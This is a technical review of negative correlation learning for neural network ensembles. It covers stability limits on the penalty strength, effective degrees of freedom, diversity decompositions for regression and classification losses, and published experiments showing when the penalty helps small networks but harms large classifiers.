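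The two limits are therefore consistent. Above M/(M − 1), moving a single member can lower the loss without bound, while between 1 and M/(M − 1), at least two members must move in a coordinated way. The gap between the limits is 1 for two members but only about 0.01 for a hundred, so Brown's limit works well for large ensembles.

The argument assumes that the outputs can grow without limit. If the networks can only produce outputs in a fixed range, the squared error has a maximum, and a λ above 1 would tend to drive members to the ends of the range instead of to infinity.

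At exactly λ = 1, the loss of the symmetrical pair is zero for every s, so training doesn't favor accurate members over very inaccurate ones whose errors cancel. This makes learner collusion possible.

### Where the weights diverged in practice

Brown and colleagues tested their limit on three regression problems. The Boston data contains 506 examples of house prices, the Friedman data 1,000 examples from an artificial formula with added noise, and the LogP data 6,912 chemical compounds. They trained ensembles of up to 16 networks with six hidden units each, and ensembles of six networks with 2 to 12 hidden units. They ran 150 trials for every setting, using five divisions of the data and 30 sets of random starting weights.

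As γ increased, the test error fell almost steadily up to a threshold value of γ, then rose sharply. Networks with γ above this threshold had extremely large weights. The search was repeated in steps of 0.01 to locate the threshold more precisely.

The threshold γ at which the weights diverged was almost the same for all three data sets and hardly depended on the number of hidden units, but it fell towards 0.5 as members were added. Most of this decline disappears on the λ scale, because the γ that corresponds to λ = 1 also falls towards 0.5.

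For large ensembles, the thresholds were close to M/(M − 1). For ensembles of fewer than ten, Brown's limit was too loose and λ = 1 was a better guide, though they report that it did not hold in every case. They left open whether it could be strictly proved. Jeffares and colleagues' theorem settles that question for the loss, but it doesn't predict exactly when a particular training run will visibly diverge.

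A run with λ just above the limit may look stable for some time. If each update moves the outputs by 0.1 times the gradient, the members' deviations grow by 0.5% per update at λ = 1.05 and double in about 139 updates. At λ = 1.5, they grow by 5% per update and double in about 14. Brown and colleagues also stopped training when the validation error had risen, which could end a run before its weights became very large.

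They suggest raising the strength gradually during training, from zero up towards the limit, but had not tested this.

### The penalty strength as a control on complexity

Reeve and Brown studied how λ affects the complexity of the resulting ensemble. They measured complexity by the effective degrees of freedom, which is how much the fitted output at each training example changes when that example's target rises by one unit, summed over all the examples. A straight line with a free slope and intercept has two degrees of freedom, and a model that exactly reproduces all N of its training targets has N.

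More degrees of freedom raise the risk of overfitting. By a standard result for models that are linear in the targets, the expected squared error on fresh targets at the same inputs exceeds the training error by 2σ²d/N, where σ² is the noise variance, d the degrees of freedom and N the number of training examples. With 200 examples and a noise variance of 1, the gap is 0.05 for 5 degrees of freedom and 0.5 for 50.

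Reeve and Brown derive an exact formula for ensembles in which the functions φ_k are fixed and training changes only the weights w_k. The simplest case shows where it comes from. Suppose that the targets contain one unit of some pattern, for instance a wave of a certain frequency, which only one of ten members can produce. The other nine contribute nothing to it. If the capable member produces c units, the average contains c/10. Training stops when the member's gradient is zero:

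(c − 1) − λ(c − c/10) = 0, so c = 1/(1 − 0.9λ)

With independent training, the member learns the pattern at its correct size (c = 1), but averaging shrinks it to a tenth of that size. With joint training, the member learns the pattern at ten times its correct size (c = 10), so the average contains it at the correct size.

In general, let μ be the average share of a pattern that the members can produce. It is 0.1 in this example and 1 if every member can produce the whole pattern. The ensemble reproduces a fraction μ/(1 − λ + λμ) of the pattern, and the effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions over all independent patterns. The table applies the formula to two ensembles of ten members with five functions each. In one, all fifty functions are uncorrelated, and in the other, all ten members have the same five.

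| λ | Fraction of a pattern that one member in ten can produce | Degrees of freedom, 50 different functions | Degrees of freedom, same 5 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 9.1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 26.3 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 45.9 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50 | 5 |

The ensemble is only as complex as its average member at λ = 0, even though it contains ten times as many weights, and as complex as one model with all fifty functions at λ = 1. Reeve and Brown prove that the degrees of freedom never fall as λ rises, and that they increase faster as λ approaches 1. In this example, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 adds about four degrees of freedom, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds almost 24. A search for the best λ in equal steps of 0.1 will therefore skip most of the range of complexity.

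The last column shows that the penalty has no effect on complexity if the members can all produce the same functions. The same is true if each member is flexible enough to fit every training target by itself, because all members can then reach zero error, which minimises the shared loss for any λ from 0 to 1.

### The relation to ordinary regularisation

Regularisation limits a model's complexity to prevent overfitting. A common form is Tikhonov regularisation (also called ridge regression or, for neural networks, weight decay), which keeps the weights small by adding a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. Reeve and Brown describe diversity as a form of inverse regularisation, because raising λ makes the ensemble more complex, while raising the weight decay makes it simpler.

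They prove an exact connection between ridge regression and negative correlation learning. Ridge regression reproduces a fraction μ/(μ + a) of a pattern, where a is the strength of the regularisation and μ depends on how large the pattern is in the model's functions. If we rescale each member's functions so that they are uncorrelated and equally large, μ is the same as in the ensemble. Setting a = (1 − λ)/λ and dividing the ridge fraction by λ then gives the fraction for negative correlation learning. At λ = 0.9, for example, a is 0.111. Ridge regression reproduces 0.474 of a pattern with μ = 0.1, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.526, as in the table.

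The factor 1/λ matters because ridge regression shrinks every pattern, including those that all members can produce, while negative correlation learning shrinks only those that some members cannot produce. A λ below 1 therefore regularises the ensemble selectively, so weight decay is not a perfect substitute for it.

Reeve and Brown also prove that joint training is never optimal when the targets are noisy, at least for fixed functions that differ between members. Suppose the true amount of a pattern is 2 and the noise in it has a variance of 1. An ensemble that reproduces a fraction h of the noisy amount in the targets has an expected squared error of 4(1 − h)² + h². Joint training gives h = 1 and an error of 1. Reducing h to 0.8 introduces a squared bias of 0.16 but cuts the variance to 0.64, for a total of 0.8. As h drops just below 1, the squared bias always grows more slowly than the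 variance falls, so some reduction in λ always lowers the expected error.

However, the best λ may be very close to 1. If only one of ten members can produce the pattern, h = 0.8 corresponds to a λ of about 0.97. With less noise, the best λ would be even higher. The theorem rules out λ = 1 itself, but it is not a general reason to prefer independent training.

People often use weight decay and the penalty together. At λ = 1, the shared loss no longer includes the members' individual errors, so of the two, only weight decay still restrains the members. Weight decay can also raise the limit on λ. Suppose two members output s and −s, the target is 0, and each member has a single weight equal to its output. Adding a times the average squared weight to the loss gives (1 − λ + a)s², which is bounded below for λ up to 1 + a. An experiment that used weight decay can therefore be stable at λ slightly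 above 1 without contradicting the theorem.

The exact formula requires fixed functions, so it doesn't apply to deep networks, which learn their functions during training. Reeve and Brown extended the connection between diversity and complexity to these networks by using a Monte Carlo method, which estimates the degrees of freedom by random sampling.

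## Does the decomposition survive the move to classification?

The ambiguity decomposition applies to squared error and a plain average, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, and people judge them by their error rate. Cross-entropy also has an exact decomposition, with a diversity term that needs no labels, if the ensemble averages its members' scores instead of their probabilities. The error rate of a majority vote has no such decomposition, and the same disagreement among members can lower or raise that error rate.

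### A combination rule for each loss

Wood and colleagues extend the decomposition by changing how the ensemble combines its members. Let ℓ(t, f) be the loss of an output f when the target is t. For each loss, they define the combined output c as the value that would give the members the lowest average loss if it were the target. For squared error, c is the mean. If the loss has a bias–variance decomposition, then

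ℓ(t, c) = (1/M) Σ ℓ(t, f_i) − (1/M) Σ ℓ(c, f_i)

The last term, the diversity, is the average loss the members would have if c were the right answer, so it doesn't depend on t.

The proof reuses the bias–variance decomposition, which averages over many imagined training runs. The same algebra holds if we average over the M members instead. The bias is then the loss of c, the variance is the members' spread around c, and the two add up to the average member loss.

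The ambiguity decomposition holds for every Bregman divergence if the ensemble combines its outputs with a matching rule. A Bregman divergence measures the gap between a convex curve φ and its tangent. For target t and output f, the loss is φ(t) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(t − f), which is the squared error when φ(f) = f². The matching rule applies the slope φ′ to each output, averages the results and applies the inverse of φ′ to the average.

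| Loss | Matching combination rule | Diversity of one set of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | Mean squared distance from the combined output |
| Poisson loss, for counts | Geometric mean | Mean minus geometric mean |
| Cross-entropy | Geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to one | Mean KL divergence of the members from the combined output |

The Poisson loss for a target t and a prediction f is t ln(t/f) − (t − f). Suppose two members predict 2 and 8 events and the target is 4. Their losses are 0.77 and 1.23, which average 1. The ensemble predicts their geometric mean, 4, so its loss is 0. The diversity is the arithmetic mean of the predictions, 5, minus their geometric mean, 4, which equals the full reduction in loss of 1.

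Some losses have a natural combination rule but no such decomposition. For absolute error, the rule is the median. In the earlier example with outputs of 10, 13 and 13 and a target of 10, the median's absolute error is 3. The average member error is 2 and the average distance from the median is 1, so the formula would wrongly give an ensemble error of 2 − 1 = 1.

### Diversity as a third part of the fit

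Each member's expected loss splits into bias and variance. Substituting this into the decomposition and averaging over training runs gives, for noise-free targets,

expected ensemble loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

For squared error, the average bias is (1/M) Σ (E[f_i] − t)² and the diversity is the expected ambiguity. Ueda and Nakano's formula instead contains the bias of the ensemble. In the earlier example of two members with mean outputs of 9 and 11 and a target of 10, the average bias is 1. If the members' outputs never vary, the diversity is also 1 and cancels it.

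The terms have the same roles for cross-entropy. Each member's bias is the loss of its central prediction, the rescaled geometric mean of its probabilities over all training runs. The member's variance is the expected KL divergence of single runs from that prediction.

Wood and colleagues argue from this formula that designers should balance diversity against bias and variance instead of maximising diversity, because all three describe how well the ensemble fits its data. They illustrate this with bagged networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units had more diversity than ensembles of networks with 100, but the larger networks had so much less bias and variance that their ensembles performed better.

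The same experiments help explain why diversity can look like a reliable predictor of accuracy. When only the number of networks changed, the squared correlation between diversity under cross-entropy and the ensemble's advantage in error rate was at least 0.99 for both network sizes. For ten decision trees of varying depth, it was only about 0.59, because depth also changes bias and variance. A strong correlation may therefore reflect what the experimenter varied more than the value of diversity.

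The matching combination rule isn't necessarily the most accurate one, as Wood and colleagues stress. They use it because it makes the decomposition exact.

### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

A neural classifier produces a score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An ensemble can average its members' scores and then apply the softmax, or apply the softmax in each member and then average the probabilities. Averaging the scores gives the rescaled geometric mean of the members' probabilities, so this is the rule that matches cross-entropy.

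With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, and it equals the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If one member gives class A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging the log odds gives the geometric mean of the odds, 3 to 1, so the ensemble's probability is 0.75. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.7.

| True class | Average member loss | Loss, averaging scores | Diversity, averaging scores | Loss, averaging probabilities | Diversity, averaging probabilities |
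|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.399 | 0.288 | 0.112 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| B | 1.498 | 1.386 | 0.112 | 1.204 | 0.294 |

With averaged scores, the diversity is 0.112 whichever class is true. The formula gives it as an average KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions q and p, KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p), summed over the classes, and it is zero when they are equal. The combined distribution is (0.75, 0.25). Its divergence is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.092 from the first member and 0.131 from the second, which average to 0.112.

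When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, the diversity is the average of ln(p̄/p_i), where p_i is the probability that member i gives to the true class and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. If the true class is A, the two members give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the diversity is 0.043. If the true class is B, they give it 0.1 and 0.5, and the diversity is 0.294. The members differ by 0.4 in both cases, but cross-entropy depends on ratios, and the ratio of 0.5 to 0.1 is larger than the ratio of 0.9 to 0.5.

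The diversity is never negative under either rule. When probabilities are averaged, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean is never smaller. Wood and colleagues call this quantity "dependency" because they reserve "diversity" for terms that don't need a label. Jeffares and colleagues define diversity as the average member loss minus the ensemble loss, so they use the word whether or not the term needs a label.

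If the ensemble averages scores, its diversity can be estimated from unlabelled data, as Krogh and Vedelsby did for regression, but the estimate needs labels if the ensemble averages probabilities.

Neither rule is always more accurate. In the example, averaging scores gives a lower expected loss only if inputs like this one belong to class A more than about 73% of the time. Averaging scores also gives a very confident member more influence. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, averaging the scores gives it a probability of about 0.01, while averaging the probabilities gives it about 0.25.

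The members also train differently under the two rules when λ is 1. Suppose the true class is A. With averaged scores, the gradient with respect to each member's log odds is proportional to 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, the same for both. With averaged probabilities, it is proportional to −p_i(1 − p_i)/p̄, which is −0.13 for the confident member and −0.36 for the undecided one, so the undecided member is pushed more strongly towards A.

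### When a vote splits

A majority vote uses each member's predicted class and ignores its confidence. If three members vote A, A and B, the ensemble chooses A and a third of its members disagree with it. The effect of this disagreement on the error depends on which class is correct.

| True class | Average member error | Error of the vote | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
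| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A is right, the two votes for A correct the third member's mistake. If B is right, they overrule the only correct member. If the right answer is a third class, all three members are wrong and their disagreement makes no difference.

For two classes, Wood and colleagues relate this to Brown and Kuncheva's earlier distinction between "good" and "bad" diversity. Disagreement is good if the majority is right and bad if the majority is wrong. Wood and colleagues separate the amount of disagreement from its effect on the error. The amount is the share of members that vote against the majority, which can be measured without knowing the true label. The effect is the average member error minus the ensemble error, which can be negative.

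They also prove that no other combination rule can make the effect independent of the label. With the three votes, for example, a rule that chose B instead of A would have an effect of −2/3 if A were right and +2/3 if B were right.

The problem remains when the disagreement is averaged over a whole test set. In each of the three cases below, three members answer 12 yes-or-no questions, each member is wrong on four, and the vote splits on six.

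| Splits with the majority right | Splits with the majority wrong | Questions all three get wrong | Errors of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The ensemble makes half as many errors as a single member in the first case, the same number in the second and 50% more in the third. Neither the members' accuracy nor their rate of disagreement distinguishes the three cases. Disagreement between pairs of members doesn't distinguish them either, because every split vote contains two pairs that disagree.

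This makes it less surprising that a search for a universal measure of diversity failed. Wood and colleagues report that Kuncheva and Whitaker compared several diversity measures for classifiers in 2003 and found that none predicted ensemble performance better than the rest.

The effect is still useful for explaining results after the fact. On MNIST, a random forest made more errors than bagged trees when both ensembles were small, but fewer when they were large. Variation between training runs reduced the accuracy of individual trees more in the forest than in the bagged ensemble, but in large ensembles the effect of the forest trees' disagreement more than made up for this. Boosting is harder to interpret because later members specialise in different parts of the data. Bias and variance therefore change as the ensemble grows, so improvements can't be attributed to diversity alone.

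### Diversity as curvature

Jeffares and colleagues prove a more general result for ensembles that average their outputs. It applies to any loss that has a second derivative. For a single output, the loss of member i is

ℓ(f_i) = ℓ(f̄) + (f_i − f̄)ℓ′(f̄) + ½(f_i − f̄)²ℓ″(f_i*)

This is a Taylor expansion around the average. The point f_i* lies somewhere between f̄ and f_i, and choosing it correctly makes the equation exact. Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

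diversity = (1/2M) Σ (f_i − f̄)² ℓ″(f_i*)

Diversity is therefore the members' squared distance from the average, weighted by half the second derivative of the loss. For squared error the second derivative is always 2, so the weight is 1 and diversity equals the ambiguity. If each member has several outputs, the product of the squared distance and the second derivative becomes (f_i − f̄)ᵀH_i(f_i − f̄), where H_i is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at a point between the average and the member.

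Diversity can't be negative if the loss is convex, because its Hessian is then positive semidefinite, which means that the loss never curves downwards in any direction. Diversity can be negative if the loss isn't convex. Take the loss 1 − exp(−(f − t)²/2), which is nearly flat for large errors. If the target is 0 and the members output 1 and 3, their losses are 0.39 and 0.99, which average 0.69. The ensemble outputs 2 and has a loss of 0.86, so the diversity is −0.17. This happens because moving the output from 1 to 2 raises the loss much more than moving it from 3 to 2 lowers it.

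Curvature also explains the difference between averaging scores and averaging probabilities. The second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the log odds is p(1 − p), whichever class is true. With respect to the probability p given to the true class, it is 1/p². At the average probabilities in the earlier example, this is about 2 if the true class is A and about 11 if it is B, so the same spread in probabilities produces a much larger ambiguity term when the ensemble is wrong.

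The theorem doesn't apply to the 0/1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. It also doesn't identify the points f_i*, but training doesn't require them, because the diversity is the average member loss minus the ensemble loss, and both can be computed. We can therefore use the shared loss from the previous section, with the new loss in place of the squared error.

### Penalties for training classifiers

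Several groups have designed other penalties for classification. Wang, Chen and Yao introduced one of the earlier ones in 2010 with AdaBoost.NC, which changes the weights that boosting gives to training examples. For each example, it finds the share of members that are right when the vote is wrong, or wrong when the vote is right. It subtracts this share from one, raises the result to the power λ, and multiplies the example's weight by that, in addition to boosting's usual update. The next member therefore concentrates on examples where the earlier members agree. Wang, Chen and Yao reported better results on new data than with ordinary AdaBoost. But the penalty depends only on the size of the disagreement, so a two-to-one split gets the same factor, 2/3 at λ = 1, whether the majority is right or wrong.

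Shoham and Permuter (2020), in *Amended Cross Entropy Cost*, started from the gradient of negative correlation learning, replaced each output with a vector of probabilities, and worked backwards to find a loss with the resulting gradient. Its penalty is the cross-entropy between a member's probabilities and those of each other member, so it needs no label. This term lowers the loss when a member gives low probability to the classes that the others favour.

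Shoham and Permuter's ensemble averages probabilities, and the true diversity then depends on the label, so their penalty is only an analogue of it. In the example with class A true, λ = 1 gives both members a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which is not proportional to the gradients of −0.13 and −0.36 from joint training. On MNIST, ensembles of five networks were 97.90% accurate at λ = 0 and 98.02% at λ = 0.5, while the average accuracy of a single network fell from 97.67% to 97.64%. They also attached ten classifiers to one large network and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The error fell from 6.2% without the penalty to 6.09% at λ = 0.1, but rose to 6.31% at λ = 0.5.

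*Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty based on the distance between the probability p_i that a member gives to the true class and the ensemble's average p̄, measured by p_i/p̄ − 1 − ln(p_i/p̄). The average of this distance over the members is exactly the diversity for averaged probabilities. In the example, if the true class is A, the two members' distances are 0.034 and 0.051, so the diversity is 0.043.

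The decomposition subtracts this distance from the average member loss, but the published training loss adds it, which would pull the members together. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that their loss reduces the distance between the members and the ensemble, but in another that a larger λ makes the members less correlated, so it is unclear whether they added or subtracted the distance in training.

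Compared with λ = 0, their method raised accuracy by 0.17 to 0.63 percentage points in six combinations of network and image data set. They report only one accuracy for each combination, so gains of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. In a search over six values from 0 to 1, the best λ was 0.0001, which is very close to independent training.

Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020), in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, use the curvature formula but evaluate every second derivative at the ensemble's own output. The resulting penalty is easy to calculate, and it is exact for squared error but not for most other losses. For the two members in the example, the approximation is very good with averaged scores, giving 0.113 when the exact value is 0.112. With averaged probabilities, it gives 0.041 instead of 0.043 if the true class is A, and 0.22 instead of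 0.29 if it is B.

The approximation can fail badly if a member gives the true class almost no probability. If two members give it 0.01 and 0.59, the approximate diversity is 0.47 and the true value is 1.36. Buschjäger and colleagues show that the error is unbounded when probabilities are averaged, because the third derivative of the loss grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. They correctly conclude that the third derivative is bounded for scores, but they put the bound below 0.038, which is too low. The third derivative with respect to one score is q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), where q is the probability of that class, and it reaches about 0.096.

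The main finding was that the best λ depends on network capacity. Small networks did better with joint training, and larger ones did better with more independent training.

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, replace the exact decomposition with an upper limit on the ensemble's loss:

ensemble loss ≤ α × (average member loss − diversity measure)

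The factor α is 1 for squared error and cross-entropy and 4 for majority voting. For squared error, the diversity measure is the ambiguity and the two sides are equal. For cross-entropy, it is the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class, divided by twice the square of the largest probability. This uses the loss's smallest curvature over the range of those probabilities, which can only understate the diversity.

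For a majority vote, the measure of diversity is the variance of the members' errors, each counted as 0 or 1. If a share w of the members is wrong, the average error is w and the variance is w(1 − w), so the upper bound on the vote's error is 4(w − w(1 − w)) = 4w². The majority can be wrong only if w is at least one half, and then 4w² is at least 1.

The limit is valid but loose. In the three cases with 12 questions, it allows 10.7 errors each time, while the vote makes 2, 4 and 6. A penalty based on it would treat the three ensembles as equally good. Ortega and colleagues also found the limit for voting quite loose in their experiments, and the limit for cross-entropy fairly tight.

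They then derive a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on the loss on new data that uses only measurements from the training data and holds with a chosen probability over random training sets. The bound is the average training loss, minus the diversity measure on the training data, plus a term that grows as the trained ensemble moves away from a distribution of models fixed in advance. Minimising the bound rewards diversity because diversity lowers the limit on new-data loss, although a lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower error.

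Ortega and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on the bound and compared them with independently trained ones. Training on the bound increased diversity and improved test results for a network with 50 hidden units that predicted wine quality and for LeNet5, a small image classifier. For ResNet20, a deeper network, it barely changed the diversity, and the results were similar or worse. ResNet20 fits almost every training example, so its average training loss is close to zero. The diversity measure can't exceed that loss, so the penalty can barely increase diversity on the training data, even though the networks may still disagree on new data.

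## What does the penalty cost each member, and when is the cost repaid?

Training with the penalty makes each member somewhat less accurate so that the ensemble's average prediction can be more accurate. This improvement usually makes up for the members' lost accuracy in ensembles of small networks, but usually not in ensembles of large classifiers.

### Regression with small networks

Brown and colleagues also compared the penalty with independent training on their three regression problems, Friedman, Boston and LogP. For each ensemble they tried values of γ in steps of 0.05, chose the best on validation data and measured squared error on test data. With six hidden units per network, the relative gain over independent training grew with the number of members on Friedman and Boston but not on LogP. When they cut the LogP networks to two hidden units, the gain grew with the ensemble there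 too, and sixteen of these networks did as well as sixteen with six units each.

In ensembles of six, the gain from the penalty shrank as the networks had more hidden units. This fits Reeve and Brown's analysis, in which independent training leaves an ensemble only about as complex as its average member. An ensemble of very simple networks then underfits, and the penalty makes it more flexible. Networks that can already fit the data alone have less to gain. On the Boston dataset, five networks with 50 hidden units each had a test error of 0.0319 without the penalty and 0.0313 with it, a difference smaller than the confidence intervals of ±0.001.

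Size is only part of the explanation, however. Brown and colleagues also trained five radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond to an input's distance from a learned centre. These networks had 50 units each as well, but the penalty cut their error from 0.0263 to 0.0229.

To compare the method with others, Brown and colleagues used an earlier paper's split of the LogP data, with 5,530 compounds for training and 691 each for validation and testing. They used 12 networks, each with six hidden units, and a γ of 0.5, equivalent to a λ of about 0.92.

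| Method | Test error on LogP |
|---|---|
| 12 networks with the penalty | 0.587 ± 0.017 |
| Gaussian process | 0.601 |
| Hierarchical mixture of experts | 0.658 |
| 12 networks trained independently | 0.769 ± 0.015 |

The penalty reduced the ensemble's error by 24%, far more than the uncertainty in either figure. The lead over the Gaussian process is too small to be meaningful. All four results come from a single split of the data, so the intervals can't reflect how much the errors would change with a different split.

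The penalty gave significantly lower error than either bagging or boosting on the Friedman data, and its lead widened as the ensemble grew. On the Boston data, both bagging and boosting were significantly better. Brown and colleagues suspected that the noise in the Friedman data favoured a method with adjustable strength, but they left that for later work.

### What the members give up

Brown and colleagues report the ensemble's error but not its members' errors, so their experiments don't show how much the penalty raised member error. The shared loss does limit the increase. It is (1 − λ) times the average member error plus λ times the ensemble error. If training finds the minimum of this loss, the average member error on the training data cannot be lower than under independent training, which already minimises it. If it is higher by a, the ensemble error must be lower by at least a(1 −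 λ)/λ, because otherwise independent training would have given a lower shared loss. The rise in average member error is therefore at most λ/(1 − λ) times the fall in ensemble error.

| λ | Extra member error accepted per unit of ensemble error removed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 1 | no limit |

At the penalty strength used in the LogP test, the rate is 11 to 1. The 12 networks may therefore have become much less accurate individually while the ensemble improved. This doesn't matter to someone who uses only the average, but it would matter to someone who used one member as a checker, because that member's mistakes can cause false rejections. At λ = 1, the members' individual errors no longer count at all, which permits learner collusion.

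*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings, points out that if classifiers trained on their averaged scores move in opposite directions without changing the joint prediction, the average member loss rises by exactly as much as the diversity. The paper still favours training on the average, because a separate loss for each member discourages extreme predictions even when several of them would average out closer to the target.

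With perfect optimisation, a λ between 0 and 1 either lowers the ensemble's training error or leaves it unchanged. If the penalty makes an ensemble worse on new data, either the solution generalises less well or training failed to find the minimum.

### 574 classification ensembles

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of the penalty on classifiers. The test covered 574 ensembles trained on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of its four members, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were LeNet and the eight-layer ResNet 8. The large ones included ResNet 18, VGG 11, WideResNet 28-10 and DenseNet.

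Each ensemble trained on the average member loss minus λ times one of four measures of disagreement:

- the exact diversity for cross-entropy, which gives the shared loss of negative correlation learning
- the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class, scaled as Ortega and colleagues had proposed
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between each member and the average of the others
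- the entropy of the ensemble's probabilities minus the average entropy of the members' probabilities

λ = 1 means joint training only with the first measure. Abe and colleagues write the strength as γ and use negative values to encourage diversity, so their γ is −λ. Their general formula has the opposite sign, but their text and their formula for the exact diversity are both consistent with this reading. They also tried negative values of λ, which discourage diversity.

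An ensemble counted as better or worse than a standard one only if its accuracy differed from the standard average by more than two standard errors. By this criterion, encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among the 134 ensembles of large networks, it worsened 61%, made no clear difference to 29% and improved 10%. Some of the large-network ensembles were less accurate than a single ordinary network.

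| Measure in the penalty | Small networks: better / unclear / worse | Large networks: better / unclear / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Exact diversity | 17 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 8 / 23 |
| Variance | 20 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 / 25 |
| Divergence from the other members | 10 / 2 / 11 | 1 / 12 / 18 |
| Difference in entropy | 16 / 3 / 1 | 7 / 10 / 17 |

The paper's totals are slightly inconsistent. One summary gives 66 of 85 small ensembles as improved, or 78%, while the counts above add up to 63 of 86. For the large networks, the counts add up to 83 worse, one more than the summary gives. These discrepancies don't affect the pattern. Nearly all the harm to small networks came from a single measure, and with the exact diversity no small ensemble became worse.

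On ImageNet, Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet 18 networks with the exact diversity.

| λ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 71.37% |
| 0 | 71.49% |
| 0.5 | 71.10% |
| 0.9 | 70.16% |

The loss of 0.4 points at λ = 0.5 is small, and the paper gives no error margins here because computing power was limited. The loss of 1.3 points at λ = 0.9 is larger and in the same direction as the results on the smaller collections.

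The percentages are rough. For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, Abe and colleagues formed their standard ensembles by choosing four networks from a pool of five. Any two different choices share three networks, so these ensembles vary less than separately trained ones would, and the two-standard-error band is probably too narrow. A narrow band inflates both the number of ensembles that look better and the number that look worse, but it can't explain why small and large networks moved in opposite directions.

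The counts also include every value of λ tested. Someone who tunes λ on validation data can choose λ = 0, so 61% is not the probability that a tuned penalty would do harm.

Discouraging diversity had nearly the opposite effect. It worsened 56% of 82 small-network ensembles and improved 4%, while 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. Abe and colleagues suggest that large networks do well partly because their predictions vary little from one training run to the next, and that discouraging diversity has an effect similar to making the networks even larger, but they did not test this.

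Splitting the test loss of ResNet 8 and ResNet 18 ensembles into average member loss and diversity showed that a higher λ reliably increased diversity, as the penalty was designed to do. In the ResNet 18 ensembles, the average member loss rose by more than the diversity. But some of the smaller ResNet 8 networks became more accurate individually, so the added diversity had no harm to offset. The limit from the shared loss doesn't rule this out, because it applies to training data, and a change that worsens a network's fit to that data can improve its predictions on new images.

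The same trends appeared in cross-entropy, in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes. They also appeared outside image recognition, on tabular data about forest cover. At every strength tested there, the penalty helped networks with two layers of 32 units and hurt networks with eight layers of 1,024 units. Networks with eight layers of 512 units improved at moderate strengths and got worse at high ones. This agrees with Buschjäger and colleagues' finding that larger networks do better with more independent training.

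### Why confident classifiers lose

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to predictions that are already confident and correct. If every member gives the true class a probability near 1, no member can go much higher, so members can only spread out if some go lower, which lowers the average. When members are uncertain, their probabilities can move up as well as down.

The next table gives two members' probabilities for the true class before and after they diverge enough to create a diversity of about 0.1.

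| Before | After | Average member loss | Diversity after | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.40 | 0.010 → 0.463 | 0.099 | 0.010 → 0.364 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.693 → 0.780 | 0.087 | 0.693 → 0.693 |

For the uncertain pair, the diversity exactly offsets the members' extra loss. For the confident pair, it repays less than a quarter of it.

For any λ from 0 to 1, the shared loss on an input is lowest when all members give the true class a probability of 1, so the exact penalty doesn't push members away from a perfect prediction. It does harm indirectly, by weakening the correction to a member that lags behind. In the pair that gives the true class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, the gradient on the second member's log odds has a size of 0.60 with independent training but only 0.37 at λ = 0.9, because the ensemble as a whole is already fairly confident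 in the right class. A large network that would have learned that example thoroughly on its own may therefore learn it less well.

Abe and colleagues examined which predictions the penalty affects by measuring what they call counterfactual accuracy. For each test image, they recorded how much the members of a penalised ensemble disagreed and checked whether a standard ensemble would have classified the image correctly. As the penalty grew stronger, the standard ensemble was right on a larger share of the high-disagreement images. A useful penalty would instead produce disagreement mainly on images that the standard ensemble gets wrong.

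This held for ResNet 8, ResNet 18 and random forests, so the test alone doesn't explain why small networks benefit. The explanation also depends on how many confident, correct predictions the networks make, since disagreement can spoil these. Large networks make many. In an ensemble of ResNet 50 networks on ImageNet, about 55% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct. Small networks make fewer, and disagreement on their other predictions is more likely to correct an error.

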